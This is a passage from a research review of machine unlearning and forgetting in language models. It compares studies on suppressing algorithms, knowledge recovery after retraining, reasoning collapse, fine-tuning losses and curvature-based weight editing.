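Before unlearning, the Qwen Thinking model and Gemma could solve problems for almost all of the algorithms. After unlearning, there were nine of the 20 that none of the three models ever recovered without hints. Suppression therefore extended from questions about an algorithm to its use in a program. It extended less far in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, where models stopped answering questions about people but could still complete their biographies.

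General damage explains only a small part of the drop. On a separate programming test, the average score fell from 55.2% to 49.6% for Qwen Thinking and from 71.8% to 65.8% for Gemma, and rose slightly for Qwen Instruct. But Gemma's score on competition mathematics problems fell more, from 82.2% to 68.0%.

When hints in the prompt described every step, Gemma's success rate on Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, rose from 0% to 88.3%. Unlearning had suppressed the models' recall of the steps but left their ability to carry them out largely intact.

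Recall of an algorithm also depends on its name. Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing the algorithm's name, without any unlearning or other change to the weights, and success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points. A developer who tests for a procedure by checking whether a model uses it unprompted may therefore be measuring how easily the model recalls the steps.

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could reinvent an algorithm it no longer knew, and they point out that unlearning may leave some of the knowledge behind. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, had the lowest forgetting score in all three models, and Gemma then solved 88.3% of the problems that needed it, probably partly from memory rather than by reinventing it. The study doesn't compare the treated models with oracles or measure how fast the algorithms return after retraining, so it is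 evidence of suppression only.

### Code and mathematics in larger models

A compiled counting program has one mechanism, and its designer knows where it is. A large language model may have several overlapping ways to reach the same answer, some memorized and some computed. That could make a procedure harder to suppress, because blocking one way leaves the others, and it could make a wrapper less compact than the 5 to 15 neurons that Jain and colleagues deleted. The small experiments show that wrappers can exist and that matching outputs doesn't establish that a procedure is gone, but they can't show how common or compact wrappers are in models that people use.

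Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied unlearning to scientific abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, then briefly retrained it on the same material. A single round of unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set by 1 to 21 points, and retraining reversed most of the drop. They also ran 100 successive rounds, each with new material. The table shows the results for gradient ascent.

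| Learning rate | Forget set: before → after unlearning → after retraining | Retained material: before → after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, but brief retraining brought it all back. The highest rate caused lasting loss but also destroyed the model. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activations had moved after unlearning. The distance was much larger in the runs that never recovered, so it gave some indication of whether the loss would last.

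They also unlearned a collection of mathematics problems in Qwen2.5 7B and describe the overall pattern as similar. They used no retain set in that experiment, because they could not say what a model should keep when it is supposed to lose mathematical reasoning. Triantafillou and colleagues raised the same difficulty about very general capabilities.

Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception. A method that updates only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. But in this test they retrained on unrelated text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so the exception may be due more to the easier test than to the method.

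The study has two weaknesses as evidence about procedures. Its main forget set mixes code with scientific abstracts, and accuracy on particular texts doesn't show whether a model can write a new program. It also has no oracle, so some of the recovery could be fresh learning from the forget set. However, accuracy on retained material also recovered, although the retraining didn't include it, which suggests that most of the ability was still there.

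Other work has suppressed programming without establishing whether the skill was gone. *Reveal and Release* uses code the model generated to train a small add-on to its weights, then subtracts that add-on. It also trains a second add-on for the abilities to keep, and adds it to the weights. The two add-ons overlapped very little, which may be why the model could lose programming and keep mathematics. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) suppressed programming by deleting neurons, which may have removed knowledge of how programs work or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code.

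*UNBIND* (2026) uses "code unlearning" to mean stopping a model from reproducing particular pieces of code, which is closer to suppressing facts than to suppressing a procedure. Its method reduces this reproduction by 97–99% while largely preserving general programming ability.

No study appears to have tried to suppress a large model's use of tools such as search engines and other software. No one seems to have repeated the oracle-matching experiment with mathematics or programming in a model with billions of weights, either. Doing so would require pretraining a second large model without any mathematics or code, and even ordinary web pages contain a good deal of both.

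### When unlearning facts damages reasoning

In the experiments on arithmetic and programming, the researchers were trying to remove a procedure. In newer models, attempts to remove something else can also damage a procedure. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that has unlearned a fact may omit it from the answer but still state it in the chain of thought. Developers therefore try to suppress the fact in both places, which can damage the model's reasoning.

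Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, compared several methods for making a reasoning model with 8 billion weights forget biographies of invented authors that it had learned. The table shows the results when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. The collapse rate is the share of responses that were incoherent streams of tokens, counting only responses that didn't reveal the facts. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for answers to questions about other authors and general knowledge.

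| Method | Answers free of the facts | Collapsed responses | Quality of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.787 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.0% | 3.9% | 0.770 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 16.5% | 18.2% | 0.660 |
| R²MU | 100% | 99.3% | 0.549 |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0% | 0.786 |

Gradient ascent preserved the other answers mainly because it hardly suppressed the facts. R²MU suppressed them completely, but almost every response was gibberish, often a loop that never reached an answer. R²MU applies RMU to unwanted reasoning steps, with a safeguard that keeps the activations for mathematical reasoning close to their original values. The safeguard didn't prevent gibberish on questions about the forgotten authors.

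The lower quality of other answers shows that the damage spread, but not exactly what the model lost, because the score combines similarity to the expected answer with how varied the wording is and doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, checked this more directly in models that handle images and text by having another model judge whether each chain of thought was valid and supported by the evidence. Every method that changed the weights lowered the reasoning score, including on material the model was supposed to keep, and R²MU did severe damage.

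Both studies propose protections that don't change the model's weights. Maccoby and Wang use a small classifier to check each sentence of the model's chain of thought. When the classifier finds a sentence that reveals an unwanted fact, the system cuts the text there, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. With this system, the model coherently refused every question about the authors it was meant to forget. Response time rose by 5.9% on those questions and by 0.8% on questions about other authors. Maccoby and Wang tested only two models of similar size and one type of fact.

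Li, Yao and colleagues change the activations while the model runs. They first find a direction *v* in the activations that is associated with recalling the unwanted facts. They then compare step-by-step solutions with direct answers to find a set of directions associated with reasoning. If *h* is the current activation and *P* is the projection onto the reasoning directions, the basic change is

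Δ*h* = (*I* − *P*)*vv*<sup>T</sup>*h*

The term *vv*<sup>T</sup>*h* is the part of the activation along the unwanted direction. Multiplying by *I* − *P* removes the part of the change that would also affect reasoning. A gate skips the change for questions that seem unrelated to the forget set.

With this protection, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 54.0% on classification questions about retained material, almost the same as its original 54.1%. Without it, the score was 34.0%. However, the unprotected version also lacked the gate, so it changed the activations for every question. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of protecting the reasoning directions from the benefit of leaving unrelated questions alone. Forgetting was also far from complete. The leakage score for the chain of thought (the average of the explicit and implied disclosure rates) fell from 82.4% to 48.2%.

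These protections limit the damage by leaving the model unchanged, so they don't stop anyone who has the weights. That may be acceptable for a company that offers a model only through its own servers.

It is also unclear whether R²MU removed the ability to reason or only suppressed it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models that had lost nearly all their accuracy recovered it after brief retraining. Neither of the studies of reasoning models appears to have retrained a collapsed model, so fine-tuning may have unintentionally suppressed the ability to reason in those models without removing it.

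## What does ordinary fine-tuning damage by accident?

Ordinary fine-tuning, like unlearning, can damage reasoning that nobody meant to suppress. This accidental damage is useful evidence about which competences are fragile, because developers who fine-tune a model to follow instructions or reason at length don't choose what it will lose. In an unlearning experiment, by contrast, the researchers choose the target, the method and the stopping point, and each choice affects how resistant a competence looks.

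In one large comparison, models tended to get worse at questions about culture and general knowledge and better at mathematics and logic. But training on different data can produce the opposite pattern, and many of the losses are temporary or easy to undo.

### Counting the answers that change

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the versions they had started from. The study tracked each question separately, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same score. A loss is a question that the model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, and a gain is the reverse.

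Some of these changes are only luck, since a model may guess right the first time and wrong the second. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. For every lucky guess there are then *k* − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy *a* has guessed correctly on a share (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions. The loss expected from chance is

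chance loss = (1 − *a*<sub>before</sub>)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*<sub>after</sub>)

and the researchers subtract it from the observed loss.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and the model answers no new questions correctly, so the observed loss is 10 points. The model was wrong on 20% of the questions before, which implies that it guessed correctly by luck on 20/3, or about 6.7%, of them. It is wrong on 30% afterwards, and 30% of 6.7% is 2 points, so the corrected loss is 8 points. Harmon and colleagues give nearly the same example but put the result at about 6 points, which doesn't follow from their formula.

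The correction is rough. It assumes that the model is as likely to be wrong after training on a question it previously guessed as on any other question, which is 30% of the time. But a model that had to guess once will probably have to guess again, and a fresh guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Chance would then explain 5 points instead of 2. If the model repeats its earlier guess, chance explains nothing. Extra training seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, so its corrected losses of 1.3 points and gains of 1.4 give some idea of the remaining noise.

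### Culture down, mathematics up

The table shows corrected losses and gains, in percentage points, for four of the models. The first two were instruction-tuned, which teaches a model to respond to requests, and the other two were trained to reason step by step.

| Category | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1 Distill Llama 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | −16.5 / +5.2 | −25.3 / +3.9 | −29.0 / +2.8 | −27.0 / +3.4 |
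| Knowledge | −15.0 / +7.5 | −20.6 / +10.8 | −11.7 / +10.8 | −25.4 / +4.1 |
| Liberal arts | −6.6 / +5.7 | −7.6 / +9.8 | −9.4 / +10.3 | −23.7 / +5.0 |
| Science and technology | −5.4 / +11.9 | −5.9 / +15.1 | −6.4 / +19.3 | −17.1 / +7.2 |
| Common sense | −5.4 / +17.5 | −6.9 / +11.2 | −8.1 / +12.6 | −26.0 / +6.0 |
| Logic | −8.4 / +14.6 | −10.9 / +17.0 | −4.8 / +28.9 | −16.8 / +8.4 |
| Mathematics | −4.2 / +19.0 | −7.3 / +19.3 | −3.3 / +35.0 | −13.1 / +15.1 |

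In the first three models, losses far exceed gains on culture, and gains far exceed losses on mathematics. The category names are misleading, though, so this pattern doesn't show that fine-tuning wears away facts and strengthens procedures. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, neither of which depends much on recalling facts. Most of the factual school subjects are under liberal arts and science, where the same three models lost much less and usually gained more than they lost. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly by how similar their losses and gains were, which makes the groups look more different than they would if they had been fixed in advance.

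Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which was trained to reason starting from a base model (one with no instruction tuning), is a clear exception. It lost heavily in every category and made a small net gain only in mathematics. The researchers read its answers and found that it often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, did even worse, losing 17.1 points in mathematics and gaining 6.9.

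Further pretraining on code affected the categories more evenly. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B lost 7.6 points overall and gained 6.2. No single category accounted for the losses, and the model lost more than it gained in mathematics.

### When mathematics suffers most

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern when they fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% of their original value in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of losses in mathematics and code. Qwen's scores held steady.

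These models already had instruction tuning, so they had less to gain from learning how to answer. Their reasoning also became less coherent, and the Llama models wrote fewer steps, which could lower a mathematics score without any loss of mathematical knowledge. When the researchers then trained the models to prefer the better of two answers, their performance in mathematics partly recovered.

Answering in other languages suffered more than mathematics did, falling by as much as 29.4% in Llama. Some of the largest changes were in propensities rather than competences. For example, the legal fine-tuning shortened Gemma's answers by 39.3%. A model's family mattered more than its size.

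The choice of training examples can matter more than the subject they teach. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL 7B to reassemble pictures cut into nine pieces, a puzzle it could never solve beforehand. The table compares three ways of teaching it. One measure of what the model already knew is its accuracy at finding a described object in a picture.

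| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Finding objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 90.0% |
| Supervised, bare answers | 400 | 80% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 75% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, on correct answers from reinforcement learning | 3,000 | 81% | 81.4% |

The training run in the last row uses the same algorithm as the one in the second row but does far less damage. The model itself generated the examples, including their reasoning, during reinforcement learning. They were therefore already fairly probable under the original weights, so learning them disturbed less of what the model knew.

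Supervised training on bare answers also lowered the model's score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images, from 62.8% to 0.0%. Guessing would score above zero, so the model had probably stopped answering in the form the test required.

### Lost knowledge or a different way of answering?

Harmon and colleagues accept that their losses may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has, and that their gains may reflect better use of old knowledge. Their own experiments provide considerable support for this objection. Models further pretrained on code appeared to forget a great deal when tested with an ordinary chat prompt, because they buried their answers in code. Most of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

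The gains in mathematics have a similar problem. Seven of the nine mathematics tasks come from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. On MMLU, the base models answered straight away, while the fine-tuned models wrote out their reasoning first, which may explain some of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because models that already had instruction tuning also gained. The 32-billion-weight s1.1, which learned to reason from about a thousand worked solutions, gained 9.4 points in mathematics and lost 3.2, with written reasoning allowed both times.

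Qwen2.5 32B's corrected score in the knowledge category fell from 69.4% in the base model to 61.3% after instruction tuning, then rose to 71.2% after the same s1.1 training. Scores for the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions also fell, then recovered much or all of the loss. A thousand worked solutions could hardly have retaught the models such a variety of facts, so many of the missing answers were probably still available after instruction tuning. However, part of the recovery may have come from longer reasoning that helped with counting objects. Culture scores continued to fall in all three s1.1 models.

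Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether an accidental loss of reasoning was permanent. Qwen3.5-9B-Base already solved 94.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both still solved about 95%. One pass of further training on a collection of everyday instructions left the second copy unharmed but lowered the first to 86.0%. With three times the learning rate, the same instruction training lowered the first copy to 59.3%.

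A single update on new worked solutions raised that copy's score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap between the two copies. Training on responses that had the format of reasoning but almost no mathematics worked just as well after twenty updates. The damaged copy therefore still had its mathematical competence, much like the models with wrappers that Jain and colleagues studied. Sheikh's method trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, which makes recovery more likely than after full fine-tuning.

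A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different solution each time, and it suffered no damage. The fragility came from repeating the same texts, so even for a single competence in one model, resistance depends on how that competence was last trained.

### Old facts that come back by themselves

A model can also stop recalling facts and then recover them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions, following the same logic as Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts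 test. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they did this after 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the training on new people.

In that experiment, the facts returned because the researchers retrained the model on similar ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found conditions in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones. They taught a small transformer about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. The answers for group A, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of the available options, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers came from group B's half.

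Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Much of it returned as training continued, although group A never reappeared in the data. It then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, with no collapse or recovery.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact into two parts. Let *z<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) be the scores that the model gives to the possible answers for old fact *a* after *t* training steps. Then

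*z<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) − *z<sub>a</sub>*(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v<sub>a</sub>*(*t*)

where *c*(*t*) is the average change across all old facts of the same type, such as home towns, and *v<sub>a</sub>*(*t*) is what remains for that particular fact.

Suppose someone in group A comes from Boston, and the model scores Boston at 8, Denver at 5 and Leeds at 4. Leeds is in the half of the options that the new people use. If training raises the score for Leeds by 5 for everyone, the model answers "Leeds". But it still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting those 5 points from Leeds restores the right answer. If training instead lowers Boston's score for this one person, subtracting the average change across people won't undo the change.

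In the trained model, subtracting the common part of the changes removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline, so the changes specific to each fact caused the lasting damage.

The common shift arises because questions about home towns all look alike to the model. An update that makes the new towns more likely for one person makes them more likely for everyone. In a simplified version of the network, the activation *h<sub>a</sub>* for an old fact changes at the rate

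d*h<sub>a</sub>*/d*t* ≈ −*α* *δ̄*

where *α* measures how much the questions have in common and *δ̄* is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all the old facts move together.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales activations to a fixed size, so the part that identifies each person shrinks as the common part grows. At first this helps the model with the new people, because what it has stored about each of them is wrong. Once it has learned their individual answers, the common part interferes and training reduces it again, which also lets the model recall the old facts.

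Palit and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, by tracking 422 real facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned details, recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall also fell but did not recover. The researchers attribute this to a product's type giving a clue to its maker, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the result comes from only one model.

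They also edited the weights directly by removing the single strongest direction from each weight update. This largely undid the collapse in the experiment with invented people and restored most of the lost facts in the one with real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of what looked like steady erasure of the product facts was a shared shift that had stayed in place.

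### Models with no room left

The slow decline specific to each fact is better evidence of real loss, and limited capacity is one reason for that loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold at most about 3 megabytes. When they trained a model of that size on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, it couldn't predict both languages well at once, whatever the mixture. A model this full can improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and prompting can't recover information it has no room to store.

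The researchers then compared two models of this size as they learned Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining and the other 17,000. To protect what the models already knew, they added a penalty for changing predictions on old material:

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + *λ* *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>new</sub>)

*L*<sub>new</sub> is the ordinary loss on the new text, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on old material before and after fine-tuning. The model generated the old material itself, so the method doesn't need the original pretraining data.

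With this penalty, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one still lost some English with every improvement in Spanish. Marek and colleagues conclude that learning something new doesn't by itself cause forgetting. A model with spare capacity forgets because nothing in the training keeps its predictions on old material from drifting.

Most of their models had at most 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it. They also tried the penalty on one larger model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. The knowledge those tests draw on could therefore survive the new training,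 and scores fell because the ordinary training objective did nothing to protect it.

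## What is lost when weight directions used by few inputs are deleted?

Most of the evidence so far comes from training a model and seeing which competences it stops showing. The result depends both on how the model stores a competence and on what the training happens to change. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a trained model's weights directly and then tested what the model could still do. Because they did no fine-tuning, their experiment tests the effect of storage alone.

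Researchers deleted the weight directions that make little difference to a language model's processing of most texts. The model could then recite very little of the text it had memorized, and it lost about a third of its accuracy in mathematics, but its logical reasoning hardly changed.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Curvature measures how quickly a model's loss on a text rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the weights move a distance *s* along some direction (a pattern of changes to many weights at once), the loss rises by about ½*cs*<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the curvature in that direction.

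When a model has memorized a passage word for word, a slight change to the weights involved can stop it from reciting the passage correctly, so the loss on that passage has high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy had already used curvature to identify memorized images, by varying the images rather than the weights.

Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses the relation. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 texts. It uses one direction only to recite a single memorized passage, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the other 999 texts. It uses a second direction for grammar, with a curvature of 2 for every text. The first direction is 25 times as sharp as the second on the memorized passage, but its average curvature is only 0.05, compared with 2 for the grammar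 direction. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few inputs use a direction, and a researcher can look for it without knowing which texts the model has memorized.

### Choosing what to delete

Calculating the exact curvature of a weight matrix takes one number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a matrix with a million weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables:

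*A* = E[*aa*<sup>T</sup>] and *G* = E[*gg*<sup>T</sup>]

Here *a* is the list of activations entering the weight matrix, *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs, and E is the average over a sample of text. *A* shows which input patterns are common and strong, and *G* shows which outputs the loss is most sensitive to. *A* and *G* each have a set of independent directions, called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Pairing an eigenvector *u<sub>i</sub>* of *G* with an eigenvector *v<sub>j</sub>* of *A* gives one direction in the weight matrix, *u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*<sup>T</sup>. The curvature of the loss along that direction is approximately the product of the two eigenvalues.

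The edit keeps the directions with the largest products until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the weights along all the others to zero. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for *G*, and 4 and 1 for *A*. The four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 90% of the total requires 45, so the edit keeps the first two directions (36 + 9) and removes the other two. Keeping 60% requires 30, so the first direction is enough. The choice does not depend on how large the weights along a direction are, so the edit removes even a large weight if few inputs use it.

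The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B. The researchers estimated *A* and *G* from about 20 million tokens of its public training text. They edited only the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, in three of the model's 32 layers (23, 24 and 25), keeping 60% of the total curvature. The method needs no forget set, but they used 500 memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete.

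### What the edited model could still do

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly for 48 tokens; afterwards, it could continue only 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of the original performance remained on each kind of task, with one example of each.

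| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept | Example, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true/false expressions, 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page, 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page, 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Historical quotations, 99.9% → 16.1% |

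The two TriviaQA rows give the clearest comparison because both use the same kind of trivia question. The model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer from its weights, but only 4 when the prompt included the Wikipedia page. The edit damaged recall of facts much more than the ability to find an answer in a text.

Broad world knowledge also survived better than single facts. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model's score fell from 75.1% to 73.1%, although the model had no text to consult.

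The larger losses in arithmetic and recall come from what the curvature edit deletes, rather than from general damage that makes precise tasks fail first. The edit did make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8. But the researchers also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off to stop a model reciting particular passages. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, yet the model still solved 61.0% of the GSM8K problems and answered 76.6% of the closed-book TriviaQA questions.

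The ranges in the table depend on which benchmarks Merullo and colleagues included. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model kept 40% of its original accuracy. On a test of counting objects, it kept 63%. Both percentages are below the table's range for mathematics.

Some of the reasoning scores are also weak evidence of robustness, because the model was already doing little better than guessing. Before the edit, it scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% at tracking three, five and seven objects through a series of swaps, where guessing would give 33%, 20% and 14%. Tasks that the model could do provide better evidence. After the edit, it still scored about 82% at working out who was lying from a chain of statements, and its accuracy at putting three objects in order from a list of clues rose from 56.4% to 60.8%.

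Zhang and colleagues reduced Llama 2 to guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, by training it on random answers. Deleting the weight directions used by few inputs lowered OLMo-2's BoolQ score only from 86.3% to 85.4%. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that training can easily suppress a competence that depends on widely used weights.

### The reasoning survives and the sum fails

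Merullo and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? The original model calculated that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same solution word for word until the last sum, which it gave as 220.

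The edited model used the right operations in the right order and got both multiplications right. Its only error was in adding three numbers. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where the researchers work, attributes most of the drop in mathematics benchmark scores to errors like this one. However, it doesn't give a count of each kind of error, and many of the edited model's other solutions differ more from the original model's than this one does.

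Results by subject on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fit the same explanation. The edited model kept 68% of its score in mathematics, 74% in chemistry and 78% in business. Many questions in these three subjects involve calculation. Its computer science score stayed at 26%, and its psychology score rose by one point.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows that setting up a problem and calculating the answer are different skills in unedited models too. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were given problems such as how much someone paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. In one version, they had to give only the expression, 12 × (50/60). In another, they were given the expression and had to calculate its value. Without writing out steps, the models were better at finding the expression than at calculating its value. Letting them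 write out steps raised accuracy on the calculations by 59 points on average, but by only 7 on expressions with letters in place of numbers.

Cheng and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B first identifies the operation, around layers 13 and 14, and then calculates the result around layer 18. When they copied the activations for "*x* − *y*" into the model while it was working on 5 + 3, its answer changed from 8 to 2.

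"Procedural reasoning" therefore covers at least two competences that respond differently to the same edit. The edit badly damaged column addition but left the evaluation of true/false expressions intact, although both are step-by-step procedures. The experiments that suppressed multiplication or counting in small models tested calculation, and their results may not carry over to logical inference.

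It is less clear that deleting these directions improves logic. The gain on true/false expressions is 4.8 points, or 12 questions if the test has 250, as the scores imply. The example of an improvement that Merullo and colleagues publish is also unconvincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the edited model reached the right answer, False, despite two mistakes. It evaluated "False or not (True)" as True, and it applied "or" before "and", although it had just stated the opposite rule.

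The choice of layers could also explain some of the split. If OLMo-2 selects the operation before it calculates, as Llama 3 does, then editing layers 23 to 25 would leave that selection intact but could still disrupt the calculation. Editing earlier layers and rerunning all the tasks would show whether logic survives because many inputs use its weights or because the model has finished the logic computation by layer 23.

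### Rare relations lose the most

The edit damaged some kinds of facts much more than others. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on naming a country's largest city and a band's lead singer changed by only a few points. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original value.

The theory predicts this, since many texts use the weights for common relations and few use those for rare ones. The result also agrees with the usual finding in unlearning experiments that rare facts are easier to suppress. But the frequency ranking is only approximate. The researchers took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, and it orders relations by how regularly the model represents them, which only tends to track frequency.

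Memorized text seems to follow the same pattern. The edited model could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, but it still completed the opening of the US Constitution. These are single examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often either text appears in the training data.

### Are the sums memorized?

Arithmetic may depend on low-curvature directions because the model has memorized the answers, as Lee and colleagues' small multiplication model may have. One of the tests was adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs. Or the model may calculate the answers, using precise mechanisms it needs for few texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

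More recent work on another model supports the second. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

The mechanism represents a number by its position in several repeating cycles, with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. In the cycle of 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0. In the cycle of 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4. In the cycle of 10, they are at 6 and 8, which add to 14, so the sum is at 4. With the positions in the longer cycles, these identify the answer as 14. Each cycle has its own group of neurons, and the groups total 28 neurons,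 about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons in layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues showed that the model uses this sum. They copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, and in most cases the model then gave the number that the months question should have produced, such as 14. When the model named the wrong month, it had often calculated the right sum but failed to convert it to a month. Their account is incomplete, though, because they had to amplify the signals to ten times their normal size to change the model's answers through the cycles alone.

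A list of memorized sums wouldn't work this way. A few dozen neurons that only matter when a text calls for addition could have low average curvature and still carry out a real procedure. But nobody appears to have checked whether OLMo-2 has the same mechanism or whether the edit disables it. OLMo-2's score on questions about dates fell by only 3 points, which counts against a simple version of that idea. A direct test would use numbers too long for the training data to have covered, because a model that had memorized its sums would fail on them even before the edit.

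### How far the pattern extends

Merullo and colleagues give detailed results for logic, facts and arithmetic only for OLMo-2 7B, so the comparison between kinds of task rests on one model. They also edited the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where recitation fell by a similar amount. They did not retrain the edited model to see how fast the lost competences return. They expect that memorized text would tend to resurface after further training and do not claim to have removed it, so by the strict tests they have shown only suppression.

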